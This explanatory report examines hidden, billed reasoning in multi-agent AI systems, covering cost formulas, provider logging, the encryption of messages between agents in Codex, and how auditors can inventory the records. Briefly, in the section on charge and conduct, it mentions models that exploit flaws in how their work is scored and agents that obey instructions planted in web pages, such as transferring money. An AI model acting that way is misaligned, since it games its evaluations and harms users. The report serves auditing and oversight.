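# Hidden reasoning and visible messages in multi-agent AI systems: measuring the cost and auditing the conduct

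## What reasoning-model agents write, pass on and are billed for

A multi-agent AI system is a group of language models, or several copies of one model, that divide a task and send each other text. Many of these models write long private reasoning before they answer. The company that supplies the model charges for this reasoning, usually without showing it, and the next model in the group receives only a short message. People who have to explain the system's bill or judge its conduct may therefore have records that leave out most of what the models wrote.

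### Tokens, reasoning models and agents

A language model takes in and produces text in small units called tokens. In English, a token is roughly four characters or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The number of tokens in a sentence can vary with the model's encoding. Providers, the companies that run models and sell access to them, mostly charge by the token. They set one price for input tokens, which the customer supplies, and another for output tokens, which the model generates.

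A chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem step by step before giving its answer. It started as a prompting trick. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the developer Simon Willison (2024) recalls that people had been asking models to "think step by step" for a couple of years before anyone sold a model built around the idea. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, use the term "reasoning model" for a model that developers explicitly train to reason at length in a chain of thought before it acts or answers. The training rewards good final answers and usually doesn't grade the chain of thought itself. The tokens in this private chain of thought are called reasoning tokens.

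The reasoning text a model writes is part of its computation. In the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, the output of a late layer can reach an early layer only through a token that the model writes and then reads back. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through written text, which Korbak and colleagues compare to working memory. They add that the text is incomplete, because other relevant reasoning can happen inside the network without appearing in it.

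Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines an agent as a language model "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is a program the model can call, such as a web search. The model requests a search, gets the result, and then decides on its next step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its Research feature from two kinds of agent: an orchestrator (Anthropic's "lead agent"), which assigns tasks and combines results, and several workers ("subagents"), which carry out the tasks. For a question about AI agent companies in 2025, each worker searches repeatedly and returns a list of companies, and the orchestrator compiles the answer.

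The messages between the orchestrator and its workers are short, and vague ones can lead to wasted work. Anthropic at first let the orchestrator send instructions as brief as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task.

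### One worker's call

A firm might run its own agents through a provider's API, the interface software uses to send requests to a model. When the orchestrator gives a worker a task, the worker may need several calls to finish it. A call is one request to the model and the response.

The request contains the worker's standing instructions, the task message and descriptions of the available tools. All of it counts as input, including the formatting tokens that separate messages.

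The model then generates its reasoning, which can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens depending on the problem, according to OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models. The firm using the model can raise or lower the amount with the effort setting, a request option with levels such as low, medium and high, but it cannot fix the number in advance. It can cap the total output, but if the reasoning uses up the whole allowance, the call can end before any visible text appears, and the firm still pays for the input and the reasoning. OpenAI advises newcomers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output together.

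When the worker needs a search, it generates a short structured request. The firm's software runs the search and calls the model again with the result and the earlier text, which the model processes again as input. The provider often charges a lower, "cached" price for this re-read context. The firm's software also sends back the worker's earlier reasoning but cannot read it, because OpenAI returns it as an opaque item, or as encrypted reasoning if OpenAI is not storing the conversation. The model can then reason again, as Anthropic's workers do after each tool result to judge its quality, look for gaps and refine the next query.

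When the worker has finished, it writes its message. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes a beta service in which OpenAI runs the orchestrator and workers. OpenAI tells each worker that text in its "final channel" goes straight back to the agent above it. The service does not send the worker's reasoning with that text.

The last item is the usage record, the provider's report of how many tokens of each kind the request consumed. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, an earlier edition of the guide, gives an example with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 (86 per cent) were reasoning tokens. The other 162 output tokens cover the visible text and possibly some formatting that is also hidden from the customer.

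| Part of the call | Does the orchestrator receive it? | Can the customer read it? | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and task message | It wrote the task | Yes | Input |
| Reasoning | No | No; at most a reasoning summary | Output |
| Request for a tool | Only if the worker reports it | Yes | Output |
| Tool result | Only if the worker reports it | Yes | Input, in the worker's next call |
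| Message | Yes | Yes, where the customer's own software carries it | Output, then input when the orchestrator takes it in |
| Usage record | No | Yes | None |

A contributor to OpenAI's developer forum worked through a bill of this kind in the thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*. The call has 500 tokens of fresh input, 2,000 of cached input, 3,000 of reasoning and 300 of visible answer. Writing *p* for the price per token of each kind:

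cost = 500 × *p*(input) + 2,000 × *p*(cached) + (3,000 + 300) × *p*(output)

Reasoning is billed at the same price as the visible answer, so the last term covers both, and reasoning makes up 91 per cent of its tokens. If the visible answer is a worker's message, the orchestrator gets 300 of the 3,300 tokens that the firm paid for at the output price. From GPT-5.6 onwards, OpenAI also charges 1.25 times the ordinary input price for writing text into the cache, which adds a term when that happens.

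### Where the arrangement came from

OpenAI introduced hidden, billed reasoning with the preview of its o1 models on 12 September 2024. Willison noted the same day that the API documentation described a new category of token, which OpenAI did not show in the response but still counted and billed as output. To make room for these tokens, OpenAI had raised the output limit to 32,768 tokens for o1-preview and 65,536 for o1-mini, compared with 16,384 for its earlier GPT-4o. These first models could not use tools through the API, so hidden, billed reasoning began with single questions and answers and came to agents later.

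In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI gave monitoring as one reason for hiding the raw chain of thought from users. The company wanted the option of checking it for signs of, say, manipulating the user. That meant not training the chain of thought to comply with policy, and OpenAI did not want to show users an unaligned chain of thought directly. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

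OpenAI conceded that the decision had disadvantages and offered a model-written summary of the reasoning to partly make up for them. Willison took "competitive advantage" to mean keeping rivals from training on the reasoning. He was "not at all happy", because as a developer he wanted to know how the model had handled his prompt. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) listed Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 beside OpenAI's models as services that charged for reasoning they did not show, though Anthropic returned the full text in encrypted form.

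### The charge and the conduct

Hiding the reasoning raises two questions that are easy to confuse: whether the bill is correct, and whether anyone can judge the agents' conduct.

Sun and colleagues put the first in a formula, given here in simpler notation. Let *T* be the number of tokens the provider generated and *T′* the number it reported, with *C* and *C′* the same for calls to models and tools. Let *v* be the value of each unit at the advertised quality and *w* its value at the quality delivered. A dishonest provider's extra profit is then

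*P* = (*T′v*₁ + *C′v*₂) − (*Tw*₁ + *Cw*₂)

where the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for tokens and calls. The first bracket is what the customer pays and the second is what the service cost to provide, leaving ordinary profit aside. *P* is zero if the counts are true and the quality is as advertised. The customer sees *T′* and *C′* but has no direct view of *T* or *C*.

A charge can look wrong without any bad intent. In July 2026 a customer posting as Ben_B (2026), in the forum thread *Gpt-5.6*, reported asking a model for a single chess move and getting four characters back. The usage record listed 21,064 reasoning tokens and 466,818 output tokens, on a request capped at 128,000. He also showed that he was billed for the reported output tokens: 13,856,978 of them on one model, at $15 per million, came to the $207.855 on his dashboard. OpenAI's support staff asked for the request identifiers and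 escalated the case, but this is a customer's allegation, not an established fault. He noticed the problem because the two token counts in the record were inconsistent. If the reasoning count had been wrong by the same factor, the counts would have matched, and he couldn't have checked them against the reasoning text because it was hidden.

Auditing an agent's conduct depends on knowing what its tokens contained. Models that exploit a flaw in how their work is scored, or that obey instructions planted in a web page, often write in their reasoning that they are doing so. Korbak and colleagues give the example "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A message reporting that the transfer is complete could be accurate and still omit the reason. The orchestrator receives only that message, so it would be no better able than a human reader to find the reason.

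Verifying the token count does little to help audit conduct, and the reverse is also true. An auditor who had a verified count of 21,064 tokens would still not know what they contained. Publishing the reasoning would help a great deal with auditing conduct, but it would not settle whether the charge is fair. Sun and colleagues point out that even when the customer can read every token, a provider can inflate the count by duplicating reasoning steps or prompting the model to ramble.

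### Four observers

The customer pays for the work and sees the request, the final answer and whatever quantities the provider reports. A customer who buys a finished agent product may see less. In 2025 the agent service Manus sold 1,900 credits for $19 a month, enough for two or three complex tasks. Sun and colleagues found that buyers of plans like this could rarely work out the true cost of a single task.

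The operator builds and runs the agent system. (In the worked call above, one firm was both customer and operator.) An operator whose own software carries the messages can log every message, tool request, tool result and usage record, but it lacks the reasoning. It has less to log if it leaves the coordination to the provider. In OpenAI's Multi-agent beta, the operator receives the messages between agents in encrypted form, and OpenAI warns users of its Agents API that the event stream is not a full transcript.

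The model provider holds the reasoning and the true token counts. It also issues the usage record and collects the money, so its word alone cannot settle a dispute about the charge. Providers do not necessarily read the reasoning they hold. Anthropic, which is both provider and operator of its Research feature, monitors patterns in the agents' decisions and interactions but, to protect users' privacy, not the contents of individual conversations. A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines holds the reasoning and the counts itself, and can read the reasoning.

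An outside auditor works for none of these parties and sees what they hand over. Sun and colleagues think that checking quantities may require a trusted auditor with partial access to internal information, such as encrypted usage records. A traffic auditor gets the messages and the usage records but not the reasoning, and depends on the operator for the messages and the provider for the counts. A trimmed log or a wrong count will look correct unless something else in the record contradicts it, as the cap and the four-character answer did in the chess case.

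## Establishing which records the auditor can read

An audit of a multi-agent system should start with an inventory of its records. For each record from a run, the auditor notes who holds it, whether anyone outside the provider can read it, and which agent it belongs to. These have to be separate entries because a firm may hold a record without being able to read it. For example, its own log may show the sender and recipient of an encrypted message but not the text. A usage record is readable, but it may combine the token counts of a dozen agents.

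Each entry also needs a date and a software version, because providers change what they return. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's coding tool Codex stopped storing the instructions agents send each other in readable form for some models, and a firm could lose those readable records through a routine update.

### What comes back with an answer

The inventory begins with the records of reasoning that a provider returns. These may be the raw text, a summary, encrypted reasoning, a separate count of reasoning tokens, or some mixture. They can differ between two services from one company, so the table below lists OpenAI's ordinary API separately from its multi-agent beta. For xAI, which makes the Grok models, the table gives the rules in xAI's *Multi Agent*. "Test" marks an entry that a firm should determine from the provider's current documentation and a trial call.

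| Service | Raw reasoning | Reasoning summary | Encrypted reasoning | Separate count of reasoning tokens | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, single model | No | On request | Yes, if OpenAI is not storing the conversation | Yes | OpenAI's reasoning guide, undated |
| OpenAI, multi-agent beta | No | Not supported | Yes | Test; one usage record covers all agents | OpenAI, undated, but covers GPT-6.2 models |
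| xAI, multi-agent beta | No | No | On request, within the workers' encrypted state | Test; usage reported for the whole response | xAI, 24 November 2026 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | No | Test | Yes | Test | Sun and colleagues, 2025 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | Test | Test | Test | Sun and colleagues, 2025 |
| Open-weight model on the firm's own machines | Yes, if the firm's software saves it | Not needed | No | The firm can count them | Follows from running the model |

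The Anthropic and Google rows have the weakest support because they rest on a 2025 survey of models that both companies have since replaced. An auditor should treat them as leads to verify. The open-weight row applies only if the firm runs the model itself. If the firm rents the same model from a hosting company, the host decides what to return.

Reasoning summaries are a poor basis for an audit because the provider can stop supplying them. In a July post on its company blog, Hyrax (2026) complained that a code-review process built on summaries now left reviewers with nothing to read before the code change itself. That is one company's account, but according to OpenAI's documentation, summaries are unavailable whenever a firm turns on the multi-agent beta.

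### OpenAI's multi-agent beta

In OpenAI's beta, the firm sends a single request, and the model that receives it becomes the orchestrator, which OpenAI calls the root agent and names `/root`. The orchestrator can create workers, which OpenAI calls subagents, and these can create their own. A tester working under a reviewer, for example, appears as `/root/reviewer/tester`. By default, three workers can be active at once. OpenAI sets no limit on the depth of the tree or the total number of workers, so nobody knows before a run how many agents the audit must cover.

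The agents coordinate through six actions, all of which OpenAI's servers carry out:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| `spawn_agent` | Creates a worker and gives it its first task |
| `send_message` | Queues a message for an existing agent without starting a new turn |
| `followup_task` | Gives an existing worker more to do and starts or resumes its turn |
| `wait_agent` | Makes the calling agent wait for an update in its mailbox |
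| `interrupt_agent` | Stops another agent's current turn but keeps its context |
| `list_agents` | Returns the tree of agents, their statuses and the last task message each received |

The response lists each action and its result as separate items linked by a shared identifier. Messages have their own item type, `agent_message`. All these items name an agent, so an auditor can reconstruct the order of events and see who did what. On an `agent_message`, however, the general `agent` label names the recipient, so sorting the log by that label would attribute every message to the agent that received it. For messages, the auditor should use the `author` and `recipient` fields instead.

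In OpenAI's example of the encrypted messages, the orchestrator creates a worker, and the log shows the worker's name and a setting called `fork_turns`, which controls how much of the orchestrator's context the worker inherits. The task and the worker's reply both appear as strings beginning "enc_". The auditor can therefore map the whole network of who wrote to whom but can't read what they wrote.

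A worker's results may be easier to recover than its instructions. OpenAI's sample programs print the text that each worker generates, labelled with the worker's name. If this text includes the worker's final answer, the firm has a readable copy of the reply, although it can't compare the copy with the encrypted original. The only possible readable copy of the instructions sent down the tree is the last task message in the result of `list_agents`. A trial run would show whether that field is readable. OpenAI has removed the field from Codex.

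Whether the auditor can read records of tool use depends on whose software runs the tool. When a worker calls a function that the firm has defined, the firm has to execute it, so the firm can log the request and the result under the worker's name. These logs are the best evidence of conduct that the firm has in the beta, which is a reason to route sensitive actions, such as payments or deletions, through the firm's own functions.

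OpenAI reports token usage for each response as a whole, in the event that closes the response, with no agent label. One run can also span several responses. On an ordinary HTTP connection, the agents finish or pause, the firm's software runs the functions they requested, and the results go back in a new request. The firm has to add up the usage from all the responses to get the cost of the run, and the total doesn't show how much each worker spent.

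OpenAI notes in its sample code that the completed response can contain items that were never streamed as separate events, so a firm that saves only the stream may miss some. The beta also turns on compaction separately for each agent, which means OpenAI's servers compress an agent's earlier context once it grows long. In a long run, an auditor therefore can't assume that an agent still had everything earlier in the log in its context.

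### xAI's multi-agent service

xAI returns less. Its service runs either 4 or 16 agents on a research question, with one of them as leader. xAI sends the customer only the leader's tool calls and final response. It encrypts everything belonging to the other agents, including their reasoning, tool calls and outputs, and includes it only if the customer sets an option called `use_encrypted_content`. The option exists so that the agents can pick up their earlier work in a later turn. It does not make that work readable.

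OpenAI's beta at least lets an auditor see that a worker existed and when another agent wrote to it. With xAI, the auditor can read only usage figures for the other agents. xAI charges for all their tokens and tool calls and reports them in two usage fields on the response, but its documentation describes no breakdown by agent.

The firm can't fill the gaps in its records by logging tool use on its own systems, because the service doesn't accept functions that run on the customer's side. It does accept remote tools that use MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside software. If the firm runs the tool's server, the server's log should show requests from both the leader and the workers, but it may not show which of them sent each request.

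On this service, the effort setting determines the number of agents. Low and medium use 4, while high and extra-high use 16. Comparing the cost of a low-effort run with that of a high-effort run therefore compares two different systems, so the inventory should record the number of agents as well as the setting.

### How Codex lost its readable instructions

Codex is a coding tool with an open-source client that runs on the developer's computer, where it reads and writes files, runs commands and logs each session. The models run on OpenAI's servers. For a large job, one agent can hand parts of the work to others. Until June 2026, a developer could open the log and read each instruction one agent gave another. *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026) gives the example "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." After that date, the log entry for such an instruction held only ciphertext.

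OpenAI merged the change into the public code on 5 June 2026. It covers the text in `spawn_agent`, `send_message` and `followup_task` under a newer protocol called MultiAgentV2. The orchestrator writes a task on OpenAI's servers, which encrypt it before it reaches the developer's computer. The Codex client stores the ciphertext but cannot decrypt it. To start the worker, the client sends the ciphertext back to OpenAI, whose servers decrypt it and give the worker the instruction. Codex already handled reasoning and compacted context this way, and the change extended the method to text that sets another agent to work.

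The rest of the log stayed readable. A developer could still see when a worker started, what commands it ran, which files it changed and what it reported back. If the worker deleted a file it should have kept, the developer could see the deletion but could not tell whether the orchestrator had ordered it or the worker had misread a sensible instruction. Pareekh Jain, an analyst whom Vaughan (2026) quotes on his Codex blog, complains more generally that developers can no longer trace failures to bad delegation, bad coordination or bad reasoning.

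At first the change affected only sessions that used the new protocol. Then, on 14 July, OpenAI released version 0.144.4 of the client, with a model list that made the protocol compulsory for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra (Vaughan, *Encrypted Subagent Delegation*, 2026). Luna, the smallest model in the family, stayed on the older, readable protocol. On the same day OpenAI removed task text from the output of `list_agents`. Sources disagree about the earlier GPT-5.5. Vaughan lists it as encrypted even when the developer has switched the protocol off, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had apparently moved it back to the readable protocol. The Decoder also reports that some handoffs failed because the worker's side could not decrypt the task.

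The main complaint is *Regression* (ignatremizov, 2026), an issue that Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, opened in the Codex repository on 13 June. He objected that the encrypted messages "remove readable task audit trail". He proposed that Codex keep sending the worker the encrypted message but also save a readable copy of the task in the local history. His own modified version of Codex, described by Vaughan (2026) in *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap*, lets the user choose encrypted delivery, encrypted delivery with an audit copy, or plain text. Another developer, quoted in the French report *L'outil CLI de Codex d'OpenAI chiffre désormais les instructions échangées* (2026), called the loss of transparency catastrophic, and some developers stopped using workers.

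The proposed audit copy would help, but nothing on the developer's computer can confirm that it matches the task the worker receives. OpenAI's servers encrypt the task before the client receives it, so a modified client has no plain text to copy. Presumably the orchestrator has to write the task twice, once for the worker and once for the log. A copy made by OpenAI's servers from the text they deliver would be much better evidence. Remizov's version also limits the payload to 8 KiB, or roughly 2,000 tokens of English, which is ample for most instructions but too little for a task with a long document pasted into it.

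The Decoder reported in mid-July that OpenAI had confirmed the change without explaining it. Outsiders guess that OpenAI wants to stop rivals from training on the instructions, or to avoid storing plain text on its servers. OpenAI plainly values such records in its own work. In *Running Codex safely*, which describes how it deploys the tool internally, the company reports that it keeps logs to "understand and audit what the agent did". According to Vaughan, OpenAI has not disclosed whether its compliance service for business customers retains readable instructions.

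Vaughan found that by 27 July Remizov's issue had drawn 27 interactions and was still open, with no official reply from OpenAI. OpenAI's documentation for the multi-agent beta is later, since it covers GPT-6.2 models, and it presents encrypted messages as the normal format. The beta is a separate product from Codex, but OpenAI does not seem to be preparing to reverse the decision.

Vaughan thinks firms subject to the European Union's AI Act have a compliance problem, and he expected its duties for high-risk systems to take effect on 2 August 2026. The EU has since moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives firms more time, but a log that omits the instructions will be just as hard to defend when the duties take effect.

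### Testing the traffic before relying on it

A traffic auditor's method depends on reading the messages, and the Codex case is a good reason to check that they are readable. After the change, the log still had an entry for every message, but the plain-text field was empty and another field held the ciphertext. A firm that only counted its message records would not have noticed that the text was encrypted.

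Documentation also won't always show which records the auditor can read. OpenAI's API reference allows the content that agents exchange to be "a plaintext or encrypted content part", so software can return either and still conform to it.

The test takes little effort. Using the same model, client version and settings as the real run, the firm asks the orchestrator to have a worker create a file with an odd name. If the file appears, the instruction got through. The auditor then looks for the odd name in the record of the orchestrator's message to the worker. Searching the whole log isn't enough, because the name will also appear in the firm's original request and in the worker's command. The firm should repeat the test for follow-up tasks and for replies, which may be treated differently, and again after every update to the client or the list of models.

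If the instructions turn out to be unreadable, the most dependable remedy is for the firm to take over coordinating the agents with its own software. The software can run each agent as a separate session and pass the text between them, so that every message is saved as a file on the firm's machines before any worker sees it. Vaughan suggests this for Codex, along with the easier option of using only models on the readable protocol. A firm can enforce that choice with a list of permitted models, but it then gives up the more capable ones.

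Two of Vaughan's other suggestions are weaker. One is to save the instruction with a hook, a small script that Codex runs before each tool call. He warns that the script may receive ciphertext, and it very probably will, because the encryption happens on OpenAI's servers. The other is to save the workers' results and read them beside the user's original request. He thinks this often gives enough context for an audit. That may be true for routine work, but it can't settle the case of the deleted file, where the dispute is about the instruction sent to the worker.

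### Records to secure before a run starts

Some of these records can't be recovered afterwards, so the firm should have the arrangements in place before the first request.

- **Versions and settings.** The exact model, client version, effort setting and limit on concurrent agents, with a dated copy of the provider's documentation. Both multi-agent services are betas, and their formats may change.
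- **Standing instructions.** Everything the firm gives the agents, plus any text the provider adds. OpenAI publishes the instructions that it inserts into its multi-agent beta, which the firm can't edit or remove.
- **Messages in both directions.** A readable copy made by the firm's own software where possible, and the result of the test described above. Where only ciphertext exists, the inventory should list the content as unreadable.
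- **The complete response.** Every item, with its agent labels and linking identifiers, saved from the finished response as well as the stream. Ciphertext is worth keeping too, as the provider might one day agree to decrypt it.
- **Tool requests and results.** Logs from the firm's own functions and from any remote tool server it controls, with times and, where available, the name of the agent.
- **Usage records.** One for each response, stored with the response's identifier, so that the firm can add up a run that spans several requests.
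- **Reasoning, in whatever form it comes.** The raw text from an open-weight model, or summaries and encrypted reasoning from a provider, with a note of anything the firm requested and did not receive.
- **The provider's undertakings.** A written answer on what it retains, for how long, and whether it would release or decrypt messages in a dispute.

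## Measuring how much of the spend is hidden reasoning

A firm can use its usage records to calculate how much of its spend went on reasoning. On single-question benchmarks, reasoning typically takes about 95 per cent of the spend, but for a coding agent that makes dozens of tool calls, it can take less than a quarter. Much of this difference comes from how often an agent re-reads earlier text, so a firm needs to calculate its own figure and can't safely borrow one from another system.

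### The cost formula

To price a run, the firm works out the cost of every call that every agent made and adds the results:

*C* = Σ [*F* × *p*(fresh) + *K* × *p*(cached) + *R* × *p*(output) + *V* × *p*(output)]

*F* is the number of fresh input tokens in a call, *K* the cached input tokens, *R* the reasoning tokens and *V* the visible output tokens. Each *p* is a price per token, and Σ sums over all calls by all agents.

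The prices stay inside the sum because they can differ from call to call. Workers may run on a cheaper model than the orchestrator, and some prices depend on the length of the input. According to *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs twice as much for input and one and a half times as much for output once a call has more than 272,000 input tokens. If a provider charges extra for writing text into the cache, the firm should apply the higher price to any newly cached text. Separate fees for tool calls, such as xAI's, belong in *C* too.

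The reasoning share is then

reasoning share = Σ [*R* × *p*(output)] ÷ *C*

A message costs money twice, as output when one agent writes it and as input when another reads it. The recipient usually keeps the message in its context, so the firm pays for it again, at the cached price, on each of the recipient's later calls. For a message of *m* tokens that stays in context for *n* further calls:

message cost = *m* × [*p*(output) + *p*(fresh) + *n* × *p*(cached)]

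Suppose output costs $20 per million tokens, fresh input $4 and cached input $0.40. A 400-token message then costs $0.0080 to write and $0.0016 to read once. If the recipient reads it from cache in 39 more calls, the reading costs $0.0078 in total, almost as much as the writing. Sending the same message to several agents multiplies the reading cost but not the writing cost.

### Example A: four agents, one call each

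This example and the next use illustrative round numbers, not measurements. Both assume prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens.

Three workers each read 2,000 tokens, reason for 8,000 and send a 400-token message. The orchestrator reads 3,200 tokens, including the 1,200 in the workers' messages, then reasons for 6,000 and answers in 800. The firm's software assigns the tasks, so no agent writes them.

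| Item | Tokens | Cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to all four agents | 9,200 | $0.0368 | 5.4% |
| Reasoning | 30,000 | $0.6000 | 88.7% |
| Workers' messages, as written | 1,200 | $0.0240 | 3.5% |
| Final answer | 800 | $0.0160 | 2.4% |
| Total | 41,200 | $0.6768 | 100% |

The run costs about $0.677, and reasoning is 89 per cent of it. Writing and reading the three messages costs $0.0288, or 4 per cent of the total, so an auditor who read all of them would see the text behind only that share of the spend. The $0.0288 includes $0.0048 for the orchestrator's reading of the messages, which is part of the input line.

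### Example B: one agent, forty tool calls

For example, a single agent might make 40 tool calls, with one model call for each. Its context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 a call as tool results and its own text accumulate. Each call adds 500 reasoning tokens and 300 visible ones. Cached input costs $0.40 per million tokens, a tenth of the price of fresh input.

The starting size is realistic for a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and calls it in a loop. Park and colleagues counted about 12,800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 11,400 in Codex.

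Over the 40 calls, the model takes in 1.96 million input tokens, and all but 88,000 of them are re-read context. The first call adds 10,000 new tokens, and each of the other 39 adds 2,000.

| Item | Tokens | Cost | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | 88,000 | $0.352 | 20.2% |
| Re-read context | 1,872,000 | $0.749 | 43.0% |
| Reasoning | 20,000 | $0.400 | 23.0% |
| Visible output | 12,000 | $0.240 | 13.8% |
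| Total | 1,992,000 | $1.741 | 100% |

Reasoning accounts for about 23 per cent of the $1.74 spent, and re-reading earlier context costs nearly twice as much. Re-reading takes a larger share in a longer run, because each extra call re-reads everything before it. Going from 40 calls to 80 would double the spend on reasoning, but the re-read context would grow 3.7 times, and the reasoning share would fall to 17 per cent.

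The result also depends heavily on the cached price. Without caching, the 40 calls would cost $8.48 and reasoning would be only 5 per cent of that. On at least some models, cached input is now cheaper than the example assumes. Park and colleagues list it at a twentieth of the fresh price for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Their prices include a 10 per cent regional surcharge from Amazon's cloud service. Without the surcharge, Opus 5.5 costs $4 for input and $20 for output, the same as in the examples, with $0.20 for cached input and $5 for writing to the cache. At those rates the run costs $1.45 and the reasoning share rises to 27.5 per cent.

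The 23 per cent counts reasoning once, when the model writes it. Some providers also keep earlier reasoning in the context and may charge for it as input. If 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each call were old reasoning, re-reading it would account for $0.23 of the input cost. Counting that $0.23 as reasoning instead of input would raise reasoning's share of the bill to 36 per cent. A firm can reasonably use this wider definition, but it should say so, since usage records rarely show how much of the input is old reasoning.

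### Evidence from single questions

The highest published shares come from tests in which a model gets one prompt and gives one response. In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) define a "reasoning cost share" using the formula above without its term for cached input. They collected 151 evaluation runs on seven benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, programming and physics, and priced them at late May 2026 list prices. Most of the token counts came from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tracks model performance and prices. The median share across the runs that used reasoning was 94.7 per cent, and several runs exceeded 99 per cent.

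The share rose with the effort setting. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it went from 76.7 per cent at high effort to 85.5 per cent at extra-high.

The three researchers work at Lenovo, which sells the kind of hardware the paper recommends for some workloads, so the paper's comparison of cloud and owned machines calls for caution. The reasoning share for cloud models, however, is based on reported token counts and list prices, which others can check. The bigger limitation, which the paper acknowledges, is that a single-question benchmark leaves out the cost of an agent's later calls taking in the output of earlier ones.

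Longer inputs and different prices bring the share down even when there is only one round. El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026), in *The Embedder's Dilemma*, gave ten language models 37 tasks in classifying, comparing, grouping and searching texts. For the search tasks, they put a whole collection of 82 to 415 documents into the prompt. Nine of the models reasoned, and reasoning accounted for 28 to 81 per cent of their cost.

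Prices explain much of that range. Qwen3.6-27B was at the top, and its output cost about 11 times as much per token as its input, judging by the paper's breakdown of tokens and dollars. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was at the bottom, with a ratio of only about two. It also produced far fewer reasoning tokens over the whole benchmark, 4.5 million compared with Qwen's 26.1 million.

### Evidence from a team of agents

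ChatDev is an open-source system that imitates a software company. Agents with roles such as programmer and tester work through a fixed sequence of stages, from design to documentation, by talking to each other. In *Tokenomics*, Salim, Khatoonabadi and colleagues (2026) ran ChatDev with GPT-5 on 30 programming tasks, from generating Fibonacci numbers to writing a chess game, and logged the tokens in every call. In the average task, 53.9 per cent of the tokens were input, 24.4 per cent were output and 21.6 per cent were reasoning.

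This study is the most relevant to a multi-agent bill because it separates reasoning from visible output, but it reports shares of tokens, so converting them to money requires prices. Its "output" category can't include reasoning, because in the design stage reasoning was 36.0 per cent of tokens and output was 3.6 per cent. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5's prices per million tokens as $1.25 for fresh input, $0.125 for cached input and $10 for output.

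For every 100 tokens, then, with costs in millionths of a dollar:

- input costs 53.9 × 1.25 = 67;
- visible output costs 24.4 × 10 = 244;
- reasoning costs 21.6 × 10 = 216.

That makes reasoning 41 per cent of the spend, visible output 46 per cent and input 13 per cent. Salim and colleagues don't report how much of the input was cached, but even if all of it had been, reasoning's share would rise only to 46 per cent. The conversion is also approximate because the published figures average each task's percentages, which gives a small task as much weight as a large one.

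The same calculation for each stage, with all input at the fresh price, gives this:

| Stage | Input, % of tokens | Visible output, % of tokens | Reasoning, % of tokens | Reasoning, approximate % of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 60.4 | 3.6 | 36.0 | 76 |
| Coding | 6.9 | 58.0 | 35.1 | 37 |
| Code completion | 47.7 | 41.7 | 10.5 | 18 |
| Code review | 51.4 | 24.7 | 23.9 | 43 |
| Testing | 60.8 | 20.7 | 18.4 | 39 |
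| Documentation | 80.2 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 39 |

Code review matters most for the total, since it used an average of 59.4 per cent of all tokens. The design stage has by far the highest reasoning share but used only 2.4 per cent of the tokens. The code completion and testing figures are less reliable, because ChatDev went through those stages in only 6 and 12 of the 30 tasks, respectively.

Input made up a large share of the tokens in these runs but at most 13 per cent of the spend. Salim and colleagues see that large share as a "communication tax" for keeping agents informed. This is partly right, but the input included instructions and code as well as conversation.

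### Evidence from agents that use tools in a loop

Coding agents look more like example B. They read files, run tests and edit code over dozens of calls. The four studies below measured what this costs, mostly for single agents, so they describe what a tool-using worker might cost rather than what a whole team might.

Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, ran the Kimi K3 model 2,700 times on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, varying the task wording and effort setting and repeating each combination 15 times. Output was 2.7 per cent of the tokens but 51.1 per cent of the cost. Fresh input accounted for 13.4 per cent of the cost, which leaves about 35.5 per cent for re-read context. The output figure combines reasoning with visible text, so reasoning could be anything up to 51.1 per cent of the cost.

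These proportions imply that output cost about 50 times as much per token as cached input. The ratio was the same in example B, but output made up only 37 per cent of the cost there, apparently because Smékal's agent wrote more for each token it re-read. He warns that the split doesn't directly apply to other systems, because it depends on prices and on how much of the input comes from the cache (96.3 per cent in his runs).

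His figures also give reason to doubt that more effort means a higher reasoning share. Between low and maximum effort, the typical cost of a run rose from $0.117 to $0.561, but output's share of that cost fell from 53.6 to 50.0 per cent, while the share for re-read context rose from 26.8 to 37.6 per cent. The extra effort produced more reasoning, but it also seems to have made runs longer, with more context to re-read.

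Bai and colleagues ran eight models on all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, four times each, and broke down the spending of one, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Re-reading cached input cost far more than any other category, and it was the largest in every phase of the work by both tokens and money. In one run that they traced call by call, output was the main cost when the agent was planning or creating a script, while new input was the main cost when it opened files or ran tests. They don't separate reasoning from other output either.

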